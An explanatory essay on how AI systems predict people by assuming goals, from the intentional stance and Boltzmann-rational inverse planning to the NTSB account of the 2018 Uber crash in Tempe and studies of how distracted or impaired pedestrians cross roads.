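# What goes wrong when AI systems model other agents as goal-directed by default

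## Predicting people by assuming they have goals

A goal-directed model predicts what another agent will do by assuming that the agent has a goal and chooses actions to achieve it. Designers of self-driving cars use such models to forecast where pedestrians will be in a few seconds, and designers of service robots use them to keep the robots out of people's way. People constantly make the same assumption about each other, mostly without noticing. Predictions based on it tend to fail when someone is looking at a phone, drunk, or pursuing a goal that nobody anticipated.

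In *True Believers*, the philosopher Dennett (1981) described a way of predicting behaviour that he called the intentional stance. An observer treats a thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its place in the world and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett compared this with the physical stance and the design stance. In the physical stance, the observer computes behaviour from the thing's material make-up and the laws of physics. In the design stance, the observer relies on the thing's purpose, as when someone expects an alarm clock to ring at the time it is set for.

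The intentional stance ignores more detail than the physical or design stance, and one of Dennett's examples shows why this is useful. An observer overhears a woman on the telephone and learns that the caller will be home within the hour, is bringing the boss, and has been asked to pick up some wine. The observer can now predict that a car will pull up carrying two people and a bottle. To predict the same thing from the motions of particles, a Martian physicist would have to calculate what happens at every junction and near-collision on the way.

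The rules for attributing beliefs and wants are generous. Under Dennett's rule for beliefs, an observer assumes that an agent believes every relevant truth its experience has made available. He conceded that this credits people with somewhat too much, since they forget things, but noted that observers are reluctant to accept exceptions. If someone stood by, awake, while another person loaded a gun, and then claimed not to have known it was loaded, observers would not believe them. When judging rationality, the observer starts from "the ideal of perfect rationality and revises downward as circumstances dictate". Dennett did not say how far to revise, and he set aside the harder cases of irrationality. He granted that tiredness, forgetting and malfunction lead to behaviour that the strategy cannot describe, and compared trying to describe it to drawing the wiring diagram of a partly melted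 amplifier.

### Why engineers adopted it

Dennett's *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) already counted artificial intelligence among the fields that use the strategy. It has practical appeal in trajectory prediction, which forecasts where a person or vehicle will be over the next few seconds. *Human Motion Trajectory Prediction* (Rudenko, Palmieri and colleagues, 2019) surveys the available methods. An engineer can project a person's current movement forward with equations of motion, which works for a second or two in open space. Learning typical paths from recordings of a particular place allows longer forecasts, but it requires many recordings, and the results may no longer hold after someone moves the furniture. The engineer can also list the places a person might be going and use a map to compute how a sensible person would get there. Rudenko and colleagues judge that this kind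 of planning tends to forecast further ahead than equations of motion and to carry over to new places better than learned paths.

Assuming that people have goals can help a predictor work in places where it has no data. In an early example, *Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians*, Ziebart, Ratliff and colleagues (2009) assumed that people walk efficiently towards their destinations, and learned from observed walks how strongly walkers avoid different features of their surroundings. A general tendency to avoid obstacles also applies in a building where nobody has recorded any walks, so the predictor can use a map and a few destinations there in place of the missing data.

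Rudenko and colleagues explicitly assume that the agents are "non-erratic and goal-directed", because otherwise the prediction problem would be much harder or even ill-posed. That makes the assumption convenient, but it isn't evidence that people behave this way. Most planning-based predictors also become imprecise or unusable when the possible goals aren't known beforehand or there are too many of them.

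### A formula for imperfect choice

Software needs sharper terms than "wants" and "sensible". A reward function is a number for each situation and action that states how much the agent wants it. A policy is the rule that fixes what the agent does in each situation. Between them stands the planner, the process, mistakes included, that turns the agent's reward function into a policy; Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split a policy in just this way. A perfect planner picks the best action every time. People do not, so the usual stand-in for them is a noisy planner, the Boltzmann model:

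P(action) = exp(β × value of that action) ÷ the sum of exp(β × value) over all available actions

The value of an action is the total reward the agent can expect after taking it. The rationality coefficient, β, sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. Suppose a walker can reach a door by a path of 10 metres or one of 12, and cares only about distance, so the values are −10 and −12. At β = 0 the walker is equally likely to take either path. The formula gives the shorter path a probability of 55 per cent at β = 0.1 and 98 per cent at β = 2. As β grows without limit, this probability approaches 100 per cent.

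The formula is used to model much more than walking. In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, Pitis (2026) calls it the default model of probabilistic choice in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems by reward, and notes that training language models on people's preferences between answers also relies on it. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) uses it as the basis for a general account of learning from human behaviour.

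Pitis justifies the exponential by assuming that the odds between two actions depend only on the gap between their values, whatever other actions are available. If one action is worth d₁ more than a second, and the second is worth d₂ more than a third, then the odds of the first over the third must equal the odds of the first over the second times the odds of the second over the third. They must also equal the odds for a gap of d₁ + d₂. If better actions always get higher odds, only an exponential turns sums into products in this way.

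The premise fails when actions closely resemble each other. If there were a second, identical 12-metre path on the other side of the flower bed, the formula would count it as a further option. At β = 0.1, the combined share of the long way round would then rise from 45 per cent to 62, even though nothing about the walker had changed.

### From steps back to goals

So far the goal was given and the formula yielded the action. Inverse planning runs the other way, from observed actions to the goal that would best explain them, by Bayes' rule:

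P(goal, given the actions) is proportional to P(actions, given the goal) × P(goal)

The last term is the probability of the goal before anyone has seen the person move. Camara, Bellotto and colleagues (2020) point out in *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II* that a pedestrian's destination is rarely known in practice. They report that the system of Ziebart and colleagues took its starting probabilities from earlier tracks or, if there were none, from features of the place such as doors and chairs.

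In a simple example, a walker on a pavement of one-metre slabs can step either along the pavement or towards the kerb. A shop lies straight ahead, and a bus stop lies directly across the road. Judging by earlier tracks, about 80 per cent of people here are heading for the shop. A step in the wrong direction adds two metres to the walk, one out and one back, so the right step is worth 2 more than the wrong one, whichever goal the walker has. (*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) scores a step in nearly the same way, by its length plus the distance still to go.) With β at 0.7, the walker takes the right step with a probability of about 80 per cent and the wrong one with a probability of about 20 per cent.

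The walker then steps towards the kerb. The probability of this step is 0.8 if the walker is heading for the bus stop and 0.2 if heading for the shop. Multiplying these by the starting probabilities, 0.2 for the bus stop and 0.8 for the shop, gives 0.16 in both cases, so the odds, which began at four to one for the shop, are now even. After a second step towards the kerb, the products are 0.128 and 0.032, which is four to one for the bus stop. The probability that the walker's next step goes towards the kerb has risen from 32 per cent at the outset to 68 per cent.

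Much of this depends on β. The same two steps give very different answers when the designer picks another value:

| β | Chance that a walker takes the right step | Probability of the bus stop after two steps to the kerb | Probability that the next step goes to the kerb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 55% | 27% | 48% |
| 0.7 | 80% | 80% | 68% |
| 2 | 98% | 99.9% | 98% |

Two steps are hardly any evidence of a person's goal when β is low, but are conclusive when it is high. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that most current Bayesian methods for learning rewards require designers to specify β, and that a wrong value can bias what the system learns or lose the signal altogether. Fisac and colleagues instead treat β as the robot's confidence in its model of the person, and estimate it as the person moves.

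Inverse reinforcement learning, or IRL, applies the same backward reasoning to the whole reward function. Instead of inferring whether a person is heading for the shop or the bus stop, it infers how much they mind distance, turns or slow roads. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) tracked 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh for twelve weeks, over more than 100,000 miles, and estimated how strongly they preferred or avoided different kinds of road and turn. Given the start and end of a new trip, their best guess at the route shared 79 per cent of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72 per cent for the fastest route. A follow-up by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, added the time of day, accidents and congestion and reached 83 per cent, compared with 62 per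 cent for models that learned which way drivers turn at each junction without any planning. This large margin is good evidence that drivers plan. However, IRL has a built-in ambiguity. A reward function of zero everywhere makes every route optimal, so it fits any driver and explains nothing. The taxi study resolved this ambiguity by choosing, among all the distributions over routes that matched the drivers' use of each road type, the one that added no further assumptions. That distribution again has the Boltzmann form, applied to whole routes.

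In psychology, theory of mind is the ability to explain and predict others by their beliefs, goals and intentions. Inverse planning covers part of this ability, and experiments suggest that people watching simple animated figures infer goals in a roughly similar way. Beliefs are the part most easily left out. If the city moved the bus stop yesterday, a person with a working theory of mind expects some walkers to head for the old spot. The kerb calculation cannot predict this because it computes every value from the designer's map alone, and so, like Dennett's generous rule for beliefs, it assumes the walker knows everything on it.

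### Distracted, impaired and atypical

People depart from the goal-directed model in at least three ways. A distracted person lacks information that the model assumes they have. An impaired person has the information but plans or moves badly. An atypical person has a goal, or a way of pursuing it, that the model does not include.

Three pedestrians each take two steps towards the kerb. The first is walking to the shop and drifts because she is reading her phone. The second is also walking to the shop but staggers because he has been drinking. The third, a teenager, is fetching a glove from the gutter. The predictor gives all three the same 80 per cent probability of heading for the bus stop. If it was given the correct goal for the first two, the shop, it would treat each of their steps towards the kerb as an accident with a 20 per cent probability. It would treat the teenager's steps the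 same way if it was wrongly given the shop as the teenager's goal. The formula has no term for where people are looking, how much they have drunk, or what lies in the gutter. Lowering its β parameter only makes the forecast less certain for all three.

In the follow-up to the taxi study, Ziebart and colleagues write that this one distribution has to account for several sources of uncertainty, including information that the person has and the observer lacks, randomness in the person's choices, and randomness in what the world does next. People's behaviour also changes as they learn, as when someone new to a town takes wrong turns and then stops taking them, but *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that Boltzmann rationality is not itself a model of learning or exploration. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), standard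 methods for training language models on human feedback similarly use a fixed β to represent how noisy the feedback is overall. The paper proposes letting β vary with the expected reliability of each judgement.

"Noise" here means that each action is independent of all earlier ones once the goal and current position are fixed, which is a strong assumption. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, illustrate this with a commuter who could take route A, B or C to work. B is the best, but the commuter takes A four days in a row. On the fifth morning, the model still predicts B with high confidence. Real departures from the model are seldom independent, since someone who is drunk or absorbed in a phone at one step is usually still drunk or absorbed at the next.

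Laidlaw and Dragan tested the Boltzmann model on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The players' goal was known, so prediction errors could not come from assuming the wrong one. Even so, in all three kitchen layouts the model predicted the players' actions no better than random guessing. Their alternative assumes that a person settles on a whole policy, with better policies exponentially more likely, so seeing a habit once is evidence that it will recur. It did nearly as well as a model trained on other people's recorded games. It would soon learn that the commuter takes route A, but not whether the reason is a bakery on the way or ignorance of route B. Laidlaw and Dragan warn that it too may perform poorly with a person who is very far from optimal.

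The Boltzmann model is still useful. It worked well for taxi drivers, who know their city, and Laidlaw and Dragan credit it with successes in robots that have to guess a person's goal and help them reach it. When people's lapses are brief and unrelated to one another, averaging over them causes little error.

Assuming a goal may do more harm at the kerb, because the answer "bus stop, 80 per cent" combines a forecast of what someone will do with an explanation of why, and either can be wrong on its own. The drunk man may well stagger on into the road, in which case the forecast was right and the explanation wrong. The teenager will stop at the gutter, so both were wrong. A car can decide correctly whether to brake even if the explanation is wrong, as long as the forecast is good. But a system that watches people to learn how to help them has to work out what they want.

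## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, where software assigned goals by type of object

At about 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own sensors and driving software. It was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) in the right-hand of two lanes, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. Herzberg was crossing 116 metres from the nearest crosswalk. The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but for the next four seconds the software predicted she would stay out of the car's way.

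The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed these predictions from data that Uber supplied. Its *Vehicle Automation Report* describes the software, and its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives its conclusions about the causes of the crash.

### From type of object to goal

The car carried radar, cameras and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The software combined their data to detect an object, classed it as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other" (unknown), and gave it the goal typical of its class. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane generally got the goal of following that lane in the direction of traffic. The software used the goal and the object's tracking history (its earlier detected positions) to generate several possible paths, which it updated with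 each new detection. If a predicted path crossed the car's own, the car changed its plan or began to avoid the hazard.

In the kerb example, the predictor started with a probability for each goal and revised these probabilities after every step. According to the NTSB, Uber's software assigned each object a goal based on its class.

There were two exceptions. The software assigned no goal to objects it classed as "other", treated them as standing still, and disregarded them as obstacles unless they were directly in the car's path. It also assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it could still use their observed velocity to predict that they would cross the road, as long as it kept classing them as pedestrians.

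Whenever the software changed an object's class, it stopped using the object's tracking history. It then treated even something that had been moving steadily for two seconds as a new object.

### The last 5.6 seconds

Seen from the car, Herzberg was walking from left to right. When the radar first detected her, she was about 3 metres out from the central median and the car was about 107 metres away. The NTSB lists each change of class and predicted path:

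| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | In the car's way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | No |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still | No |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | No |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left lane, next to the car | No |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and along the left lane | No |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | No |
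| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | No |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still | Partly |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane | Fully |

When the software kept classing Herzberg as a vehicle or a bicycle for long enough, it predicted that she would travel along the lane, parallel to the car. When it classed her as "other", it assigned her no goal, so it predicted that she would not move. After most changes of class, it also briefly predicted that she would stay still, because it had no earlier positions to work from. None of these predictions had her walking into the car's lane.

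By 1.5 seconds before impact she was already partly in that lane. The software planned to steer around her on the right, which would have worked for a stationary object, but she was walking to the right. Within 0.3 seconds the manoeuvre was no longer possible.

The software then correctly recognised that she was in the car's way and that this was an emergency, but it still did not predict that she was crossing. It had just classed her as a bicycle again, and it assigned a bicycle in the car's lane the goal of riding along that lane.

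Projecting Herzberg's current movement forward, the most basic of the methods that Rudenko and colleagues survey, would have predicted her path better than any goal the software could assign her. The positions and lane widths in the final report imply that she was walking at roughly 1.8 metres a second. She entered the left lane, which was about 4.1 metres wide, 3.9 seconds before impact. At a constant pace she would have reached the car's lane 2.3 seconds later, 1.6 seconds before impact. This closely matches the recorded data.

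Under Bayes' rule, a goal that starts with zero probability stays at zero, however far she walks. If a predictor like the one in the kerb example had instead started with a probability of 1 per cent that she was crossing and 99 per cent that she was following the lane, then with β at 0.7, each metre she walked sideways would have multiplied the odds of crossing by about four. After four metres, which took her a little over two seconds, the probability of crossing would have been about 72 per cent.

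### Lost history or a missing goal

The final report gives three reasons for the wrong path: the software never identified Herzberg as a pedestrian, it dropped her history each time it changed her class, and it could not assign the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk. Templeton's commentary *NTSB holds hearing on Uber Fatality* (2019) disputes the third. The crosswalk rule applied to objects classed as pedestrians, and the software never classed her as one, probably because of the bicycle. Templeton sees the discarded history as the real technical fault. He argues that classification errors happen all the time in self-driving systems and that engineers rely on tracking to make up for them.

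He is right that the rule for pedestrians never came into play. The analysis in the NTSB's final report states that the software could identify pedestrians but had no jaywalking goal to assign them. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reported instead that the software could not class anyone as a pedestrian except near a crosswalk, and a sentence in both of the board's reports can be read that way. If the software had identified Herzberg as a pedestrian and kept her in that class, it could have projected her path from her velocity, which would have served her better than assigning her the goal of a bicycle.

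I would be too quick, though, to put everything else down to lost history.

The NTSB's timeline lists no change of class between 2.5 and 1.5 seconds before impact. During that second, the software recorded the "bicycle" moving sideways by nearly two metres but kept predicting that it would ride along the lane. The NTSB cautions that the prediction drew on more factors than the timeline includes. Still, keeping the object's history may not have been enough to correct the prediction while the only goal the software assigned to a bicycle was to follow its lane.

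### What the drug use explains

Laboratory tests found no alcohol in Herzberg's blood, but did find 2.126 micrograms of methamphetamine per millilitre and an inactive by-product of cannabis. According to the NTSB, this level of methamphetamine "strongly indicates impairment and chronic misuse", and the drug can severely affect perception and judgement. Herzberg could have seen the car's headlights from the moment the radar detected her, but video shows her looking towards the car only about one second before the collision.

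The board could not determine whether she failed to see the car, misjudged its speed or expected it to brake. It concluded that her crossing was "possibly due to diminished perception and judgment resulting from drug use", and listed the crossing as a contributing factor, after the failings of the operator and Uber.

Herzberg's impairment may explain why she walked out in front of a car and did not get out of its way, but it does little to explain the software's predictions. Her recorded positions fit a person walking steadily across a road, and the software would probably have given a sober person pushing a bicycle along the same line the same classes and forecasts. She was atypical for the software because its model did not include her goal of reaching the other side.

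That goal was not unusual. The median had brick paths that looked like a walkway, although signs prohibited crossing there. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. Uber used motorised dummies to train operators for such encounters, but its software could not assign a pedestrian the goal of jaywalking.

### The brakes, the operator and the company

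The software did not brake when it detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had built in a one-second delay, which it called action suppression, because it was worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The delay applied whenever avoiding a collision would take a deceleration of more than 7 metres per second squared, or a build-up of braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. During the delay, the software checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over. No alert sounded when the delay began.

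After the delay, the car would brake if braking within those limits could still prevent the crash. Otherwise it would only sound an alert and slow down gradually. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Removing the delay alone would not have prevented the crash. Judging by the recorded speeds, braking at once within the same limits would have reduced the impact speed to roughly 30 mph.

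The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving because Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between commands from the two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a standard Volvo and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

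The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was streaming a television show on a phone. She looked down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, including five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to react. It named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash.

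The board's list of contributing causes included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its poor oversight of operators and its failure to guard against automation complacency, which is people's tendency to stop watching a system that rarely fails. Uber had no safety division and seldom reviewed the videos from inside its cars. About five months before the crash, it had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. Uber's safety plan therefore depended on another doubtful prediction about a person, that an operator assigned to watch the road would keep watching it.

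Templeton agrees with the board's ranking of the causes, because every test car has flaws that would lead to a crash if nobody was paying attention. This is a good argument for blaming the supervision, but it doesn't make the faults in the prediction any less serious. The courts dealt only with the operator. Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, according to *What's my role?* (2024), an analysis of responsibility for the crash. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

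### The repair and Uber's re-simulation

Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018 with changes to prediction and braking. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed, and it could give a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road outside a crosswalk. Uber removed action suppression and let the car brake hard even when this would only make a collision less severe. It also raised the limit on how quickly braking could increase, from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed, and changed the frequency of its radars so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on.

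At the board's request, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software to estimate what difference its changes would have made. Uber reported that this version correctly classed Herzberg as a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, and predicted that she would cross into the car's path. Uber said the software would have begun braking more than 4 seconds before impact and prevented the crash.

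This is useful evidence that the sensors had collected enough information in time and that better software could use it. It is unclear which change made the difference, because the September version contained "other changes" besides the ones Uber described to the board. The new software also recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian early, so the result is only weak evidence of how well the repaired prediction would handle someone the software still misclassified, which was the situation in Tempe.

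A more general problem with re-simulation is that once the simulated car brakes, it is no longer where the real car was when its sensors recorded the scene, and the people around it might have reacted to the braking. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) raises this problem for simulators learned from data, since a simulator that matches the recordings may still be inaccurate after the car leaves its recorded path.

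*AETHER* (2026) tested driving software among vehicles that either replayed their recorded movements or reacted to the test car. Collisions that were not the software's fault ended 195 of 656 runs when the other vehicles replayed their movements, but the number fell to 9 when they reacted. In nearly all of the 195, a vehicle ran into the back of the test car.

This probably matters less in Uber's case. The new software reportedly started to brake with more than 4 seconds and over 70 metres to go, and the car could stop from 44 mph in about 2.1 seconds of full braking. Small errors in the simulated positions would not use up that margin.

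A harder problem is that Uber tested the software on a crash its engineers already knew about and reported the result itself. New UN rules on automated driving require manufacturers' virtual testing tools to meet strict credibility criteria, according to UN News (2026). When Uber ran its simulation, the United States had no federal standards for assessing automated driving systems.

One crash also cannot show how often the new software would brake for people who were not going to step into the road, because a car that braked for every pedestrian near the kerb would have passed the same test. Uber told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased after it removed action suppression, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh.

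## How distracted and intoxicated pedestrians behave

Herzberg's drug use explains little about Uber's wrong forecasts, but phones and alcohol do change how people cross a road. Prediction systems need to account for changes in when people step off the kerb, how fast and how straight they walk, where they look, and how short a gap in the traffic they accept. Researchers have studied this behaviour by watching pedestrians from the roadside, fitting them with eye-tracking glasses and putting them in simulators.

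### How many walkers use a phone

Ropaka, Nikolaou and Yannis filmed three city-centre crossings with traffic lights in Athens for an hour each. In *Investigation of traffic and safety behavior of pedestrians while texting or web-surfing*, they report that 16.6 per cent of 2,280 pedestrians were using a phone or headphones, with 142 texting or browsing, 124 listening to music and 113 talking. For *Smartphones and Pedestrian Behaviour*, Suriakova and Sucha (2021) had observers watch 2,689 people at a crossing without lights in Olomouc, in the Czech Republic. There, 15 per cent were using a phone or headphones, with 195 holding a phone and 215 making a call or wearing headphones.

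Other counts differ widely. Ropaka and colleagues cite a study near four German schools in which 10.5 per cent of students were looking at a phone or typing on it, and a Chinese study in which a third of pedestrians were using one. *Interaction Effects of Pedestrian Behavior, Smartphone Distraction and External Communication* (Lanzer, Koniakowsky and colleagues, 2023) cites rates of between 20 and 30 per cent from observations in several countries.

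Some of this variation comes from what the observers counted. Headphones account for a third of the Athens total, and someone listening to music can still watch the road. To set the starting probability that a pedestrian is looking at a screen, a designer would do better to use the 6 per cent who were texting or browsing in Athens, or the 7 per cent who were holding a phone in Olomouc. Interviews in Olomouc suggest far heavier use, with 44 of 89 people saying they used a phone while walking every day or almost every time they walked. But they aren't necessarily looking at it when they reach the kerb.

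### Late starts and fewer glances

Gruden, Ištoka Otković and Šraml (2021) had young adults wearing eye-tracking glasses walk a 740-metre route in Maribor, Slovenia, twice, first while checking social media and then without a phone. Their paper, *Safety Analysis of Young Pedestrian Behavior at Signalized Intersections*, covers 12 people at three crossings with traffic lights. They took an average of 2.1 seconds to notice the green light without the phone and 3.0 seconds with it, and the slowest reaction rose from 7.8 seconds to 14.6. When using the phone, they spent 83 per cent of their looking time on it. The share spent on the red light fell from 13 per cent to 3, and the share on the pavement from 17 per cent to 4.

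Gruden and colleagues measured this delay up to the first look at the green light, but a predictor needs to know when the pedestrian steps off. Some participants followed the people around them and looked at the light only when they were already crossing, so they had stepped off earlier than their "reaction time" suggests. The phone walk also always came first, so by the second round everyone knew the route and its lights. With only 12 people, the difference was significant at the 90 per cent level but not at the usual 95.

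Lanzer and colleagues ran a larger virtual-reality test with 115 people. Their results imply that a phone task delayed the first step into the road by about a third of a second. A car at 30 mph travels about 5 metres in that time.

Estimates of how much phone use slows pedestrians differ. In Maribor the average speed fell from 1.61 metres a second to 1.57, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Gruden and colleagues cite an earlier roadside study in which people using devices took 18 per cent longer to cross, while Ropaka and colleagues cite one that found no significant link between speed and talking or texting. Ropaka and colleagues' own study in Athens found that people who were texting slowed down more than others as the crossing filled up, but it modelled the two groups separately, so its figures don't isolate the effect of the phone.

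Walking speed varies more between people than it does with distraction or intoxication. Gruden and colleagues mention a study in which older pedestrians averaged 0.75 metres a second, about half the speed of the young adults in Maribor. A predictor gains more accuracy about speed from recognising that a pedestrian is old than from detecting a phone.

The evidence on looking is more consistent. In the Lanzer experiment, people typically glanced at the traffic fewer than 20 times before crossing, and a phone task reduced that number by about eight. In an apparent exception, Suriakova and Sucha found no difference in Olomouc between phone users and others in whether they looked both ways before entering the road, although people holding a phone paid less attention to the traffic. Both results can be true, because a person can look once in each direction and then go back to the screen.

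Other results from Olomouc deserve less weight. Suriakova and Sucha conclude that people holding a phone crossed safely less often. But they put people who looked both ways, saw a clear road and then turned to the phone in a separate category instead of counting them as crossing safely, so this conclusion partly follows from the definition. They also report in their abstract that holding a phone made a difference in how often people stepped out in front of cars that had to give way, but they report no such difference in their results section.

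Phone users may also stray from the crossing. Ropaka and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Pešić and colleagues in which people who were texting or viewing content were more likely to finish crossing outside the markings. That could matter for software that, like Uber's in 2018, applies different rules to pedestrians away from a crosswalk.

In Athens, Ropaka and colleagues counted a near miss whenever a pedestrian and a vehicle came within two seconds of each other. Each additional person on the crossing lowered the odds of a near miss by about 7 per cent for undistracted pedestrians, but raised them by about 9 per cent for those who were texting. The figure for texting is based on 142 people and falls just short of statistical significance. Ropaka and colleagues suggest that attentive pedestrians notice danger early by watching others, while a crowd makes it harder for distracted ones to see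 the traffic.

### Looking, listening and hurrying

Pedestrians using a phone look away from the road and think about something else. Tian, Markkula and colleagues (2022) tested these two distractions separately in *Impacts of visual and cognitive distractions and time pressure on pedestrian crossing*. Sixty people aged 18 to 68 walked across a one-lane road in a room-sized simulator in Leeds, choosing between gaps of one to eight seconds in a line of cars moving at 30 mph. In one set of trials, they searched for upward-pointing arrows on a real phone. In another, they listened to a series of numbers and, after each one, said the number before it. In a third, they saw a timer and tried to cross as quickly as they safely could without running.

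| Task | Start of crossing | Time taken to cross | Crossings made in a 3-second gap | Crossings with less than 1.5 seconds to spare | Crossings too late for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 37% | 29% | 21% |
| Arrows on a phone | No clear change | 0.06 s longer | 37% | 34% | 20% |
| Listening to numbers | 0.07 s earlier | 0.07 s longer | 40% | 36% | 18% |
| Time pressure | 0.18 s earlier | 0.10 s shorter | 49% | 44% | 10% |

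The last column counts crossings in which the next car would have arrived before the person reached the other side. This happened in a fifth of the crossings without any task, which is far too often for real traffic, so the differences between tasks are more believable than the rates themselves.

The phone made people walk more slowly, while the listening task also made them accept shorter gaps. Under time pressure they took many more short gaps but partly compensated by setting off sooner and walking faster, which halved the number of crossings that were too late. Morrongiello, Corbett and colleagues (2015) had already found, in *Using a Virtual Environment to Study Pedestrian Behaviors*, that both children and adults took more risks when short of time.

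The phone barely changed the average starting time, but in five-second gaps it more than doubled the standard deviation, from 0.20 seconds to 0.44. It also slowed people more when they had more time to cross. In three-second gaps they crossed as fast as they did without the phone, but in eight-second gaps they took 4.25 seconds instead of 3.69. Tian and colleagues think people give the phone less attention when the situation demands more of it.

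This adjustment sometimes failed. In six trials, people using the phone let a five-second gap go by and then crossed in the four-second gap that followed. Nobody did this in any other condition. They had probably missed the first gap while looking at the screen. An observer who assumed they had seen both gaps would find the choice irrational.

Studies disagree most about distractions that leave the eyes free. *How distraction affects pedestrian response* (2022) reports that people responded more slowly during phone calls than when undistracted or listening to music. But the listening task in Leeds made people start slightly earlier. Ma, Yan and colleagues, in *Modelling cognitive load using drift-diffusion models in pedestrian street-crossing* (2026), found slower decisions, like the 2022 study, and their experiment helps explain the conflict.

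In one experiment, 25 people watched a car on a screen that would arrive in 2.5 to 4 seconds, and were asked to press a key when they wanted to cross. In half the trials, they also counted how often they heard a particular letter. Counting made them more likely to cross in front of the car when it was 2.5 or 3 seconds away and less likely when it was 3.5 or 4 seconds away. They also took longer to decide while counting, and the virtual car hit them more often.

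Ma and colleagues used drift-diffusion models to compare three explanations of how counting affects decisions to cross. In these models, evidence for and against an action builds up, with random disturbances, until it reaches a threshold. Counting might weaken people's response to the evidence about the car, add a constant push towards or away from crossing, or increase the random disturbances. The first explanation best fitted the choices and response times, and best matched a brain signal that tracks the build-up to a decision. Larger disturbances would also make choices depend less on the car's arrival time, but they tend to speed up decisions, and these participants slowed down.

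In both experiments, mental load led people to accept more gaps of about three seconds, which they would otherwise often have refused. It delayed their start in only one experiment, possibly because people in Leeds could watch a line of cars and see a gap coming, while the car on Ma and colleagues' screen appeared suddenly.

### When the car signals to the pedestrian

A driverless car cannot wave pedestrians across, so engineers have proposed putting lights or text on the outside of automated vehicles. Lanzer and colleagues tested a light strip that flashed turquoise as a car stopped. Their participants, mostly students, crossed a virtual two-lane road eight times, once for each combination of three factors: whether the signals were on, whether three virtual pedestrians were also crossing, and whether the participant was doing a memory task on a phone.

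Without the phone, people crossed faster, felt safer and reported less effort when the signals were on. With the phone, these benefits disappeared. Distracted people, unlike attentive people, felt safer and found the crossing less demanding when others were crossing too.

The signals still had some effect on distracted people. Everyone tended to start less than a tenth of a second earlier when the signals were on, and there was no sign in the analysis that the phone removed this effect. People also made more mistakes on the phone task when the signals were on, so they had probably noticed the lights.

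Lanzer and colleagues suggest that distracted people rely on others because this is familiar and takes little attention. That fits what happened in Maribor, and also in Olomouc, where people in groups relied on their companions more if they were using a phone. But this is still an interpretation, and participants spent on average only about 3 per cent of their time looking at the other pedestrians. If they were following them, they must have done so using glances and peripheral vision.

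Pedestrians can also feel safer in a group without being safer. In the experiment, the virtual pedestrians always crossed in front of a car that was stopping, but in Athens, people who were texting had more near misses when the crossing was more crowded. Lanzer and colleagues also excluded six participants who repeatedly crossed in earlier, shorter gaps, although such people are among the most important to predict correctly.

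Signals can mislead attentive people too. *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested text displays on cars in a virtual multi-lane street with 45 participants aged 20 to 28, none of whom had a phone task. Some displays gave advice, such as "Walk", and others described what the car was doing, such as "Braking". Without displays, people waited 11.7 seconds on average before crossing. Displays on cars in the near lane alone cut the average wait to between 7.6 and 8.9 seconds, but displays in both lanes raised it to between 13.4 and 15.0.

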